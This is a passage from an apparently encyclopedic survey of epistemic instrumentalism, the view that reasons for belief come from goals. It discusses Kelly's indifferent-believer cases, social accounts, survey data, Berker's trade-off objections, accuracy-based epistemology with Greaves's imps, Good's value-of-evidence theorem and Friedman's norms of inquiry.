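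Willoughby also criticizes Côté-Bouchard's proposal that all agents, simply by being agents, have the goal of acting for genuine reasons. Following the evidence as a rule would serve this goal. Willoughby replies that people often say they want to be healthy or rich, and mention even minor events like nearly choking on a chip, but almost never say they want to act for genuine reasons. This is weak evidence that they lack the goal, because a goal that comes with being an agent might be too basic to mention, and Willoughby himself thinks people can have goals they have never thought of.

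His general argument is better. A universal instrumentalist needs reasons that exist in every possible case and that come from usefulness. These reasons also can't be as plentiful as Schroeder's, or there would be equally good reasons to ignore the evidence. But what is useful depends on circumstances, as a knife is useful for cooking but not for meditation. It would be very surprising if following the evidence were useful in every possible situation. The main support for the claim that it is useful in every situation is our judgement that even very strange believers have epistemic reasons. Universal instrumentalists therefore need to trust this judgement more than Kelly does, because he uses it only to support the much less surprising claim that epistemic reasons are not instrumental.

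### The aims of a group

Michelle Dyke accepts Kelly's point that people's own goals can't account for all their epistemic reasons, but she still thinks those reasons are instrumental. In a 2021 paper, she proposes that they come from the aims of the groups people belong to. As Müller and Díaz explain the view, groups with epistemic aims use standards to guide their members in promoting those aims, and a member has a reason to believe something when the standards call for it. Kelly can then still have a reason to believe something about Russell despite his lack of interest, provided that he belongs to a community with such aims.

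The proposal also helps with Worsnip's example of the anxious worker. Her evidence that she may lose her job seemed to give her a different kind of reason from the one her anxiety gave her. Dyke can explain the difference by saying that the evidence matters because of the aims of the worker's community, while the anxiety matters because of her own aims.

Willoughby objects that a group's aims don't automatically give its members reasons. He might belong to a community that pursues sexist ends, but this would give him no reason to pursue them. Dyke doesn't require members to share or endorse the group's aims. If she did, the reasons would depend on individual goals again, and Kelly's examples would again count against her view. If she counted only aims that are worth pursuing, her view would be harder to reconcile with naturalism, as Steglich-Petersen's view is.

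People can also belong to groups whose standards conflict. Imagine a chemist in a sect who finds documents showing that its founder was a fraud. The sect tells its members to dismiss such documents. If the sect wants the truth, Dyke can say that its standards serve that aim badly. If it wants only to preserve the founder's reputation, Dyke can say that this aim isn't epistemic and that the chemist's reasons to believe the documents come from her scientific community. But then a sect member who belonged to no other community would seem to have no epistemic reason to believe the documents, and neither would a hermit who belonged to no community.

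In *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?*, Scott argues that the turn to communities is a mistake because it loses what attracted people to instrumentalism and doesn't convincingly solve the too-few-reasons problem. Scott defends the individual version by appealing to the fact that people can't choose their beliefs at will.

### Grimm and the possible needs of other people

Stephen Grimm reached a different social view in 2009, starting from a dilemma about the value of truth. If only truths that interest us are worth believing, it is hard to see why we would call a careless belief about dust on a desk unjustified. If all truths are worth believing, then so are trivial ones, which Grimm finds implausible. He is also dissatisfied with a suggestion he attributes to Ernest Sosa, that we can judge beliefs by how well they aim at truth while staying neutral on whether truth is worth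 having. Grimm says that when we call a belief unjustified, we seem to reproach the person who holds it, not merely assess a performance.

The reproach would make sense if other people had a stake in what she believes. According to Berker's *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Grimm judges a belief by how well it serves everyone's practical goals, and holds that a person is obliged to preserve something if doing so could possibly help others achieve their goals. Someone might one day need even a trivial fact, so a person who is careless about it can let others down.

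Berker finds this obligation deeply implausible, since nobody is obliged to keep a random sheet of paper smooth in case someone else needs an uncrumpled one. Grimm could say instead that the paper's possible use gives us only some reason to preserve it. But that reason would be about as slight as the one from the quiz show.

Berker also thinks that appealing to practical goals brings back the counterexamples that troubled Kornblith. Suppose everyone in a village would be happier falsely believing that its football team once won the cup, and the belief would do no harm. The belief would serve the villagers' shared goals, but the league's records are still a reason to reject it. Finally, Berker points out that if a trivial belief matters merely because it might become useful, philosophers who value only interesting truths can say that any truth matters because it might become interesting. They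 could then answer Grimm's dilemma without adopting his social view.

### Norms that communities enforce

In *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, Hannon and Woodard also look to the community, but they don't think its goals give every member a reason. They start from the fact that people need true beliefs but can't find out everything for themselves. People have to rely on what others tell them, and those others may be lazy or believe what they want to be true. Like Sharadin, Hannon and Woodard draw on Dogramaci's idea that shared rules for forming beliefs reduce this risk.

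Communities keep people to these rules by teaching them to children, praising careful thinkers, calling careless ones irrational, and withdrawing trust from people who form beliefs badly. Most people eventually follow the rules without thinking about the benefits. Hannon and Woodard, drawing on Bernard Williams, suggest that this makes the rules more useful, because a person who followed the evidence only when it suited her would be a poor source of information.

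Hannon and Woodard conclude that epistemic norms are "in force because they are enforced". The norms apply to Kelly's beliefs about Russell whether or not he cares, much as a rule of etiquette applies to a dinner guest who doesn't care about manners. A host can rightly call the guest rude without supposing that the guest has any reason to behave differently. Hannon and Woodard call epistemic norms "inescapable" in this sense, but deny that they give people reasons regardless of their goals. They accept that a person may therefore have no reason to believe something she ought to believe, which many philosophers would regard as a contradiction.

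Hannon and Woodard's outsider is Peter Railton's "anti-epistemologist", who is indifferent to truth and scorns people who stick to the evidence. They say we can criticise him for believing badly even if he has no reason to do better. Williams made a similar point about a man who is nasty to his wife and can't be moved to change. We can call him cruel without claiming he has a reason to be kinder. Hannon and Woodard add that real anti-epistemologists would be extremely rare, because careless beliefs usually damage a person's other goals or lead to bad habits. When we tell such a person that he does have a reason, we may just be endorsing epistemic norms or trying to reform him.

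Hannon and Woodard's view avoids Willoughby's objection to Dyke because it doesn't need group aims to produce individual reasons. But on their view, a person with excellent evidence may have no reason to believe what the evidence supports, which is what Kelly most wanted to deny. Their view also relies heavily on blame. Derek Parfit held that we can't blame people for failing to do what we think they had no reason to do, and Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that warranted blame for beliefs is a problem for most forms of instrumentalism.

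The account leaves out reasons for belief that don't depend on other people. Suppose a castaway who will never speak to anyone again finds an old magazine with a photograph of Russell writing with his left hand. Nobody will rely on her word or think less of her for believing carelessly, but the photograph still seems to count in favour of believing that Russell was left-handed, just as it would have at home. She may feel bound by her community's norms because she absorbed them before the shipwreck, but that wouldn't explain why she is right to treat the photograph as a reason.

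Hannon and Woodard think it is misguided to ask which epistemic norms are true, because norms are tools and we should judge them by their usefulness. They can therefore criticise the sect that forbids doubt about its founder, since its rules make its members unreliable informants. But the sect enforces its rules, so by Hannon and Woodard's slogan those rules are in force. Hannon and Woodard could answer that only norms belonging to a legitimate practice bind people, and that epistemic norms solve problems faced by virtually all human beings. However, a sect might care much more about unity than about accurate information, and its rules might serve its goals very well. Kelly's question about the indifferent person then also applies to such a group.

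### Two surveys about indifferent believers

Willoughby suggested testing how widely people share the judgement that indifferent believers have epistemic reasons, and Müller and Díaz did this in their two surveys. They recruited participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned each to the story of Nancy and Delaware's official drink, Francine and the donated tree, or Romy and the phone directory.

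Participants then marked four statements about the character as true or false. The table shows how many gave an answer that conflicts with Kelly's description of such cases.

| Statement about the character | Kelly's answer | Disagreed, first survey (of 189) | Disagreed, second survey (of 301) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is interested in finding out the truth about the matter | False | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers true beliefs to false ones about it | False | 69 | 106 |
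| She has other goals that true beliefs about it would promote | False | 24 | 61 |
| She has access to reliable information about it | True | 50 | 65 |
| At least one of the four | | 109 | 174 |

Hardly anyone thought the character was curious. Many more thought she would still rather be right than wrong. This is close to Sosa's suggestion that, other things being equal, we would prefer any belief of ours to be true. Willoughby doubts that such a preference explains much. Other things being equal, people would also rather win a game of chess than lose it, but they don't treat reasons to play well as binding on everyone.

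Participants next used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate their agreement with further statements, where 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing. For these ratings, Müller and Díaz kept people who thought she had other relevant goals, because many instrumentalists think so too, but excluded anyone who rejected another part of Kelly's description. This left 88 people in the first survey and 152 in the second.

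In the first survey, participants agreed that the character has reasons to believe the proposition (6.19 on average) and, almost as strongly, that it is appropriate for her to believe it (6.00). They agreed about equally that she should believe it (5.59) and that she ought to (5.50). Responses did not differ significantly between the stories. The paper also reports averages of 5.44 and 5.64 for "ought", which seem to come from the 80 and 127 people who accepted all four parts of Kelly's description. If so, people who thought that none of the character's goals was at stake agreed about as strongly as the rest that she ought to believe the proposition.

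These ratings pose a problem for Steglich-Petersen's view that evidence permits belief without giving a reason for it. Participants agreed at least as readily that the character has reasons to believe as they did that believing is appropriate. But "reasons" is ambiguous, as Müller and Díaz point out, and some participants may have been thinking about what would explain her belief.

Müller and Díaz also asked participants to rate statements based on the rival views, to see which theory best fits these judgements. They checked whether people who agreed with a statement also tended to agree that the character ought to believe. The table uses the fuller figures from their preprint. A correlation of 0 means no such tendency, and 1 means a perfect match.

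| Idea in the statement | Average rating, first / second survey | Correlation with "ought", first / second survey |
|---|---|---|
| She should prefer to follow the available information | 4.99 / 4.70 | 0.55 / 0.39 |
| Her community has an interest in reliable testimony or belief | 5.69 / 4.05 | 0.37 / 0.14 |
| Ignoring the information could lead to bad decisions later | 4.32 / not asked | 0.05 / not asked |
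| Ignoring it could lead to other false beliefs, with bad results | 3.93 / not asked | 0.13 / not asked |
| She ought to follow it, and this doesn't depend on preferences | 4.39 / 4.82 | 0.38 / 0.27 |

The surveys gave little support to Schroeder's idea. People who thought that ignoring the information could lead to harmful false beliefs were not significantly more likely to say that the character ought to believe. The results for Dyke's idea were mixed. In the first survey, agreeing that it is valuable for people in our community to be able to trust each other's testimony correlated moderately with "ought" judgments. Müller and Díaz thought this wording focused too much on trusting what people say, so in the second survey they asked whether the character's social group values beliefs that fit the available information. They found no significant correlation.

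In both surveys, when Müller and Díaz analysed all the statements together, only the one about what the character should prefer predicted agreement with "ought". They take this to favour instrumentalists such as Steglich-Petersen, who tie epistemic reasons to aims that people should have. But Kelly could accept the statement too. If evidence gives people reasons whatever their goals, it is natural to add that they should prefer to follow it. In the first survey, the statement was even that the character should prefer this "for whatever reason".

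Müller and Díaz recognise this problem. They reply that participants agreed less with the statement closer to Kelly's view, that the character ought to follow the information regardless of preferences. That is true of the first survey, where this statement averaged 4.39 and the other 4.99. In the second survey, according to the preprint, participants agreed with it more, with averages of 4.82 for this statement and 4.70 for the other.

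The surveys show that non-philosophers also make the judgement Kelly relies on, at least if they accept his description of the cases, but not that the judgement is correct. Willoughby's hypothesis about an overextended shortcut predicts the same ratings, and Hannon and Woodard would expect people raised to enforce epistemic norms to apply them to Nancy. No character in the surveys cared about the answer, so the results don't show whether people think caring about it strengthens a reason for belief. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a version in which Nancy has bet money on Delaware's official drink. If people thought she had the same reason to believe her friend with or without the bet, Steglich-Petersen would have more to explain away. Kelly and Willoughby could both accept that result, because they agree that people make the judgement and disagree about whether it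 is true.

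## Giving up one truth to gain many

Kelly's cases are about people who lack a goal that a true belief would serve, but instrumentalism also has trouble with people who care a great deal about truth. In Worsnip's example, an angel tells someone that if she believes that 2 + 2 = 5, she will gain the power to discern the truth perfectly on every other matter. If she wants true beliefs, believing this one falsehood serves her goal far better than refusing. So if her reasons for belief come from that goal, she has an excellent epistemic reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, even though the belief would plainly be irrational.

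Worsnip agrees that it might make sense for her to get herself to believe it, just as it might make sense for the athlete to hire a hypnotist. But the angel rewards the belief, not the effort of acquiring it, so the belief itself is her means to the goal. An instrumentalist who wants to agree with Worsnip and still call the belief irrational has to explain why serving her goal doesn't make it rational. The instrumentalist can't do this by setting practical goals aside, because the reward consists entirely of true beliefs.

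### Firth's scientist and Berker's objection

Roderick Firth discussed a case of this kind in 1978. Berker's *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* (2013) uses a version by Richard Fumerton. A scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he doesn't. Her only chance of a research grant is with a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she lies too badly to fool its review board. With the grant, she would discover many important truths and correct many of her mistakes.

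Suppose she thinks it 5% likely that God exists. If a true belief is worth 1 to her and a false one −9, believing in God has an expected value of 0.05 − 0.95 × 9, or −8.5. If the grant would bring her 100 new true beliefs, their value far outweighs this expected loss. But most people would agree with Berker that her belief in God would not be epistemically rational.

Berker's objection applies more broadly than Kelly's, to any theory on which what people ought to believe depends on what promotes true belief, whether or not they have that goal themselves. A theorist can avoid Kelly's objection by judging beliefs against a goal the believer may not share, as a chess coach judges moves. But Berker's objection still applies, because the scientist's belief promotes the goal regardless of who has it. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, argues that views based on the usefulness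 of truth to a community have a similar problem, since they could condone trading some members' true beliefs for others' when this helps the community.

Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, for example by allowing a doctor to kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Berker argues that theories which assess beliefs by how well they promote truth ignore the separateness of propositions. In his view, whether someone is justified in believing in God does not depend on whether the belief would help her gain other true beliefs. Berker accepts that sacrificing one person for others is sometimes right, but thinks that sacrificing the truth about one proposition for the truth about others never makes a belief justified.

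### Foley's restriction to the present

Foley's version of the goal is to believe truths now and not to believe falsehoods now. This seems to handle the scientist's case, because she will make her discoveries later, and they don't make her current beliefs any more accurate.

Berker and Worsnip find the restriction ad hoc. People who want the truth about a difficult question have reason to spend months investigating it, and a goal limited to the present would give them no such reason. Foley could reply that people also have longer-term goals, but that only the goal of having the truth now determines which beliefs are rational. This is sensible as a definition, and Kelly's own definition also concerns only the evidence a person has at the time. But it doesn't explain why people's reasons for belief should come from this goal alone. Few people who want the truth care only about having it now,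 and if their longer-term goals also provide reasons for belief, the scientist again has a reason to believe in God.

The restriction also fails when the loss and the gain come at the same time. Berker imagines a man who is remarkably good at introspection. Whenever he forms a belief about the world, he immediately forms several true beliefs about that belief, such as when and how he formed it, then several about each of those, and so on. If he forms three about each belief and stops after three levels, every belief about the world brings him 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 true ones. One day he concludes from pulling the petals off a daisy that a woman loves him. Even if she doesn't, he now has 39 true beliefs for one false one. If no other conclusion would have brought him as many, this belief best serves Foley's goal, even though the man has no evidence that she loves him.

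Another of Berker's examples is less convincing. In it, someone knows that exactly one of three equally plausible propositions is false, gives up trying to work out which, and goes on believing all three. Berker objects that this person's two true beliefs would outweigh the false one. But each proposition is two-thirds likely to be true, so if she minds a false belief less than twice as much as she values a true one, each belief is worth having on its own, and she isn't sacrificing one for the others. The example shows that pursuing truth can lead people to believe things that can't all be true, which is a different problem. She could avoid it by having a credence of two-thirds in each proposition.

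Assessing policies doesn't avoid the objection either. Berker describes someone who, whenever she considers whether a number is prime, concludes that it isn't. She is right 83% of the time for numbers up to 1,000 and 92% of the time for numbers up to a million, and her success rate approaches 100% as the range grows. If nothing better is available to her, this policy serves the goal of truth very well, but it also leads her to believe that 7 isn't prime. Berker uses the example against reliabilism, the view that beliefs are justified when they come from a process that mostly produces true ones. It also counts against instrumentalists who say that a generally useful policy gives people a reason to follow it every time.

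### A mathematical case for matching the evidence

The most developed attempt to derive epistemic norms from the value of truth uses credences, or degrees of belief, instead of all-or-nothing beliefs. According to Konek and Levinstein's *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017), its central idea is that accuracy is the fundamental epistemic good and that epistemic norms bind people because following them is a good means to accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, averaged over propositions if there are several.

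Suppose a detective's evidence makes it 70% likely that the butler did it, and she has a credence of x that he did. Her inaccuracy will be (1 − x)² if he did it and x² if he didn't, so her expected inaccuracy is

0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21.

This is lowest, at 0.21, when x is 0.7. It is 0.25 if she stays at 0.5 and 0.30 if she becomes certain of his guilt. The same reasoning works for any probability. So a detective who wants an accurate credence, and who chooses among credences as a sensible investor chooses among shares, will match it to her evidence exactly.

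Joyce's theorem that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate belongs to the same programme. Richard Pettigrew has extended the programme by combining measures of accuracy with rules from decision theory, such as maximising expected value and avoiding options that are worse than some alternative whatever happens. He uses them to defend norms beyond the laws of probability, including the norm that credences should match known chances. This partly answers the complaint that the laws of probability are too permissive. These arguments look like what an instrumentalist needs because, unlike betting arguments for coherent credences, they don't appeal to money.

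But the detective's calculation depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If inaccuracy were plain distance instead of squared distance, her expected inaccuracy would be 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, which is lowest when she is certain of the butler's guilt. Defenders of the programme therefore use "strictly proper" measures, on which anyone whose credences are probabilities expects those credences to be more accurate than any others. An instrumentalist needs a reason to think that people's goal is accuracy in this sense, and can't just choose the measure that gives the right answer. The calculation also doesn't explain why the evidence makes guilt 70% likely, which it takes as its starting point. Finally, it assumes that the detective's credence has no effect on whether the butler did it.

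### The imps

Hilary Greaves dropped that last assumption in 2013. In her example, Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. Each will come out to play, independently of the others, with a chance of 1 − q/2, where q is Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her. Emily knows how they decide, and she also has a credence about whether each of the ten will come out.

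The table shows the sum of her expected squared errors if she matches her other ten credences to the chances.

| Credence that the child is there | Chance that each of the others comes out | Error about the child she sees | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, the total is 1 + 3q − 1.5q², which falls steadily as q goes from 1 to 0. So Emily minimises her total inaccuracy by being certain that the child she sees isn't there. *Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson 2019) divides the totals at q = 1 and q = 0 by eleven to get averages of 10/44 and 1/11. With n children in the summerhouse, the total is n/4 at q = 1 and 1 at q = 0, so denying what she sees lowers her total inaccuracy if n is at least five. Foley's restriction doesn't avoid this result, since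 Emily holds all eleven credences now.

Joyce and Weatherson reply that Greaves has left out most of Emily's opinions. If Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her and that the others will all come out, she must also have credences about every combination of these claims. For example, she must be certain that the claim "the first child is there if and only if the second comes out" is false, when it is true. Joyce and Weatherson calculate her average inaccuracy over all the propositions that can be built from the original eleven. Taking the bribe roughly doubles it, from a Brier score of about 0.25 when she believes what she sees to about 0.5.

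This is because Emily would be certain of a complete description of the garden that is wrong in one detail. She would then be wrong about exactly half of the combined propositions, which is as inaccurate as coherent credences can be. But she would score just as badly if she were wrong about all eleven children. Someone who is right about ten of the children seems closer to the truth than someone who is wrong about all of them, so a defender of Greaves could reasonably prefer the simpler count.

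Joyce and Weatherson also acknowledge that their result doesn't cover every bribe. They describe someone who knows that one event has a 90% chance of happening and another has a 50% chance. If she raises her credence in the first from 0.90 to 0.91, the second will become certain. Even if we count every combination of the two events and treat them as independent, her expected inaccuracy falls from about 0.15 to 0.05. The result doesn't help with Worsnip's angel either, because the only false belief in that deal is that 2 + 2 = 5. The angel ensures that all the others are true, including those about combinations.

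Joyce and Weatherson reject Berker's claim that it's never right to make one belief less accurate for the sake of others. They imagine a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Joyce's theorem implies that he could lower his Brier score whatever happens. Raising both credences to 0.5 would do this, although it would make one of them less accurate. Joyce and Weatherson think he should make the change anyway. Berker could agree, but on the ground that evidence for rain is equally evidence against no rain, so the forecaster's credences don't fit together as a response to his evidence. An instrumentalist who explains coherence by its contribution to accuracy can't give this answer, and so can't simply adopt Berker's ban on trade-offs.

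### Holding the facts fixed

Early accuracy theorists considered only cases in which a person's credences don't affect the facts. Restricting the theory to such cases would avoid Emily's problem without settling what she should believe. Konek and Levinstein extend the theory to her case by distinguishing the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it.

Konek and Levinstein use an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he does, but if the detective writes "butter" when he has bought margarine, the mistake is in her record. For Konek and Levinstein, an action is good when it changes the world in the desired way, and a belief is epistemically good when it fits the world as it is. If all Emily wants is accurate credences, taking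 the bribe would be her best action. But there is a child in front of her, and a credence of 0 that there is one fits that fact as badly as possible. So they conclude that taking the bribe would leave her in an irrational state.

Most people would want this verdict, and it is hard to reach without holding the facts fixed. An instrumentalist might instead propose that a person's reasons to believe something come only from her goal of being right about that particular question. The scientist's discoveries would then be irrelevant to whether she should believe in God. But even with only one question at stake, trying to bring about accuracy can lead someone away from her evidence. In the earlier example, the athlete's chance of winning is 0.2 + 0.1x when her credence that she will win is x. Her credence equals the chance it produces when it is about 0.22. But if she chooses the credence that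 minimizes her expected inaccuracy, which is 0.8x² − 0.3x + 0.2, she will choose 0.1875. Her chance of winning is then about 0.22, so she is slightly underconfident. Her expected inaccuracy is lower there because lowering her confidence makes her more likely to lose, and a more likely loss is easier to predict.

The instrumentalist's remaining option is to accept the trade. Joyce and Weatherson note that Greaves finds intuitions divided and that some philosophers may think such bribes are sometimes worth taking. The bribes may well be worth taking if the question is what Emily should try to make herself believe. But if the belief itself is epistemically rational, someone looking straight at a child can be rationally certain that no child is there. The instrumentalist set out to explain why people have reason to follow their evidence, but would now be saying that they sometimes have more epistemic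 reason to go against it.

### Whether this is still instrumentalism

Konek and Levinstein call their theory consequentialist because it derives what people should believe from how accurate they expect different belief states to be. Joyce and Weatherson are less sure that the label fits. A consequentialist about action will recommend unpleasant medicine for later health, whereas accuracy theorists of this kind tell people to have whatever credences best track the truth right now. They judge credences by whether they are accurate, not by whether they cause accuracy.

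Getting vaccinated to avoid the flu is very different, because people do it for its effects. Anscombe's detective could make her record accurate by slipping butter into the man's basket, and if an accurate record were her only goal, doing so would be instrumentally rational. But that wouldn't show that "butter" had been the right thing to write when he had only margarine.

Accuracy theorists also don't claim that anyone wants accuracy. Kelly's evidence about Russell determines which credence has the lowest expected inaccuracy, whether or not Kelly cares about accuracy. If accuracy theorists say he has a reason to adopt that credence even if he doesn't care, the reason doesn't come from his goals. If they say he has a reason only when he wants accuracy, they are instrumentalists and face Kelly's objection. They also have to explain why someone who wants accuracy shouldn't get it by taking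 a bribe. They can answer by holding the facts fixed, but people pursuing goals don't normally ignore the effects of what they do.

Gélineau replies to Berker that justification can be closely connected to truth without our treating true beliefs as something to promote. On this view, a belief is justified if the person forms it in a way that is likely to produce a true belief. The scientist's belief in God fails this test however many discoveries it leads to, because the prospect of a grant doesn't make God's existence more likely. Gélineau can therefore explain why justification has to do with truth without relying on anyone's desire for truth. An instrumentalist could accept this account, but would still need to say why a person who wants as many true beliefs as possible should care whether each of her beliefs is justified.

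## Looking for evidence and responding to it

Kelly denies that instrumental rationality explains why people should believe what their evidence supports, but he thinks it governs much of the rest of their thinking. In one of his examples, he hears a noise behind him and turns round to find out what made it. Turning round is rational as a means to finding out, and a colleague who doesn't care what the noise was has no such reason to turn. But if Kelly then sees a cat beside a broken vase, he has a reason to believe that the cat made the noise, regardless of why he turned round.

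Goals also guide reasoning that goes on entirely in someone's head. Another of Kelly's examples is working out a 20% tip. If the bill is $43.50, a diner can find 10%, or $4.35, and double it to get $8.70. She takes these steps, rather than countless others that would be just as correct, because she wants to know what to leave. But her goal doesn't make $8.70 the right answer, and preferring to leave $6 would give her no reason to believe that $6 is 20% of the bill.

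Kelly also uses Gilbert Harman's example of a man locked out of his house. The man could draw many conclusions from what he knows, but he wants to get in, so it makes sense for him to think about whether he left a window open. If he then remembers closing all the windows, he has a reason to believe that he can't get in that way, however unwelcome the thought is.

Kelly concludes that theoretical rationality, the kind people show in thinking about what is true, is a hybrid of instrumental and epistemic rationality. The instrumental part includes choosing questions and gathering evidence, and the epistemic part includes responding correctly to the evidence. He imagines someone who always follows the evidence but never investigates anything, and someone who investigates well but doesn't believe what the evidence supports. Suppose a lazy doctor judges correctly that her patient has a 30% chance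 of pneumonia but doesn't order the X-ray that would settle the matter. A stubborn doctor orders the X-ray but keeps her original guess when the image contradicts it. The lazy doctor already follows her evidence, so she needs advice about which tests to order, but that advice wouldn't help the stubborn doctor.

An instrumentalist could say that both doctors fail in the same way, because both do badly at getting the truth about their patients. But suppose each doctor is now on a train, and the person coughing is a stranger whose health is none of her business. The lazy doctor no longer has a reason to arrange an X-ray. But if the stranger is holding up an X-ray of his own clear lungs, the stubborn doctor still has a reason not to believe that he has pneumonia.

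### Papineau's elderly man

Papineau argues in *Normativity and Judgement* that all norms about what to believe derive from moral or personal values. On this view, truth, like the speed of a car, is something people may want and that may matter morally, but nothing about truth itself requires anyone to pursue it.

Papineau describes an elderly man who would be upset to learn how likely he is to develop cancer, so he arranges to avoid evidence that might disturb his belief that the chance is low. Papineau also describes an adolescent who has learned that people with an inflated view of themselves tend to be happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that will make him think too well of himself. Papineau doubts that either of them is doing anything wrong. Neither wants the truth, and morality doesn't seem to demand it of them. True beliefs help people get what they want only when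 the beliefs bear on something they might do, and the elderly man may be unable to do anything about cancer.

From this, Papineau infers that neither person is "in any sense obliged to comport their beliefs to the evidence". But the elderly man's case supports only the claim that he needn't look for evidence. Suppose his doctor, who doesn't know about his wishes, mentions that his chance of cancer is 40%. It may have been sensible to stay away from the clinic, but he now has strong evidence about his chance. If he says he still has no reason to think it is above 5%, because he never wanted to know, he makes the same mistake as a film-goer who overhears the ending and says she has no reason to believe it because she never wanted to know. Kelly can agree with Papineau that people sometimes have no reason to seek the truth, and still hold that evidence gives them reasons for belief once they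 have it.

Papineau acknowledges in a note that his examples involve avoiding or pursuing evidence, not refusing to fit one's beliefs to evidence one already has. He doubts that people can deliberately refuse to do this. But only examples of such refusal could show that it is sometimes proper, so his conclusion about fitting beliefs to evidence lacks support. His wider view doesn't depend on these examples, and he still defends it in *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013). He also complains that norms of judgement independent of all values would have no intelligible source. This is a version of the argument from naturalism, so Worsnip's reply applies here too: it is no less mysterious how goals could give people reasons.

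The adolescent's plan is harder to carry out than it looks, because his evidence includes facts about how he collected it. If he asks only friends who praise everybody, he learns almost nothing about his talents from their praise. To end up with an inflated opinion of himself, he has to forget or ignore how he chose those friends, and if he ignores it, his opinion doesn't fit his evidence.

In general, someone who responds correctly to evidence can't expect an investigation to raise her confidence on average, because her present credence must equal the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. Suppose the woman in Kelly's example, who looks further only into topics where her evidence is unwelcome, thinks each of ten comforting claims is 40% likely. She investigates each until her credence is either 80% or 0%. She should expect about five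 to end up at each figure. She will have more comforting beliefs, but she will have no hope left for the rest.

### What free evidence is worth

Whether it makes sense to avoid evidence depends partly on what a person could do with it. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem about this in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains the theorem and its history. Good was answering a puzzle from A. J. Ayer about betting on a horse. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, the horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. Both probabilities are correct on this view, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet using the second.

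Good answers that using more evidence leads to better choices. He assumes that a person chooses the act with the highest expected value, and that when she learns something, her new probabilities are her old ones conditional on what she has learned. His theorem is that if she can make a free observation before choosing, the expected value of observing first is at least as high as that of choosing now, and higher unless the same act would be best whatever she observed. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

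The idea behind the proof is simple. Let P(k) be the probability that the observation has result k, and let V(j, k) be the expected value of act j given that result. Then

Σₖ P(k) · maxⱼ V(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(k) · V(j, k).

On the left, she looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right she chooses without looking and so picks a single act for all results. She can't do worse on the left, because after looking she could always choose the act she would have chosen without looking.

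Suppose a student is choosing a career, and H is the hypothesis that she doesn't have an inherited condition that would make her hands shake. Act A is to train as a surgeon, which is worth 100 to her if H is true and 0 otherwise. Act B is to train as a radiologist, which is worth 60 either way. H is 50% likely, and she can take a free test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not H is true.

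| Situation | Probability of H | Value of A | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 50 | 60 | B, worth 60 |
| Test favours H | 80% | 80 | 60 | A, worth 80 |
| Test counts against H | 20% | 20 | 60 | B, worth 60 |

The two results are equally likely, so taking the test is worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70, compared with 60 for choosing without it. The gain comes entirely from the chance that the result will change her decision. If the test were only 60% accurate, a favourable result would make surgery worth 60, no better than radiology, so she would gain nothing from the test.

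Now suppose that merely knowing the result would worry her, whichever way it came out, and that this worry lowers the value of taking the test by 15, to 55. She then does better to choose without taking it. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the test is no longer free. She should avoid the test whenever knowing the result would lower its value by more than 10. For Papineau's elderly man, no decision depends on the evidence, so he does better to avoid it if it would cause him any distress.

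Evidence can also be worth avoiding when looking for it changes the facts. For instance, an employer who keeps checking whether her staff are loyal may make them less loyal. It can also be worth avoiding when someone expects to respond badly to it, like a gambler who knows he will see patterns in a list of past roulette results. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, Good's theorem also doesn't hold, under the plausible existing theories of choice, for people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can say only that H is between 30% and 70% likely.

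None of these reasons for avoiding evidence affects what to believe once it arrives. If the student's test result comes in the post and counts against H, then H is 20% likely on her evidence. Her worry may be a good reason not to open the envelope, but it doesn't make the test less reliable.

An instrumentalist might try to explain this too with Good's theorem. Good recognised that the theorem might seem to justify only gathering new evidence, whereas Ayer's puzzle was about using evidence one already has. He answered that a person's present evidence is like a written record, and that consulting it is one more observation, which is worth making if it has no downside. An instrumentalist could then treat responding to evidence as a way of looking for it. But Good's proof assumes that a person who consults the record will adjust her probabilities to what it contains. It gives her a reason to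 consult the record without explaining why she should believe what the record supports. And if consulting the record would be painful enough, the theorem doesn't give her a reason to do even that.

### Friedman's windows

Kelly's division of labour seems to let people follow both kinds of norm at once, but Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, argues that norms of inquiry conflict with familiar norms of belief. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek verb meaning to seek.) Friedman imagines spending an hour outside Grand Central Station in New York to count the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore most of what is going on around her. She also has to put off drawing conclusions from what she already knows, such as what time it is in Shanghai. The conflict is between two principles:

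- If someone wants to find the answer to a question, she ought to take the necessary means to finding it.
- If someone has excellent evidence for a proposition, she may form the belief that it is true.

Suppose working out the time in Shanghai would make Friedman lose count of the windows. The principle about means then forbids her to work it out now, but the principle about evidence permits it. The conflict is worse if people must believe whatever their evidence supports, because she can't do that and keep counting.

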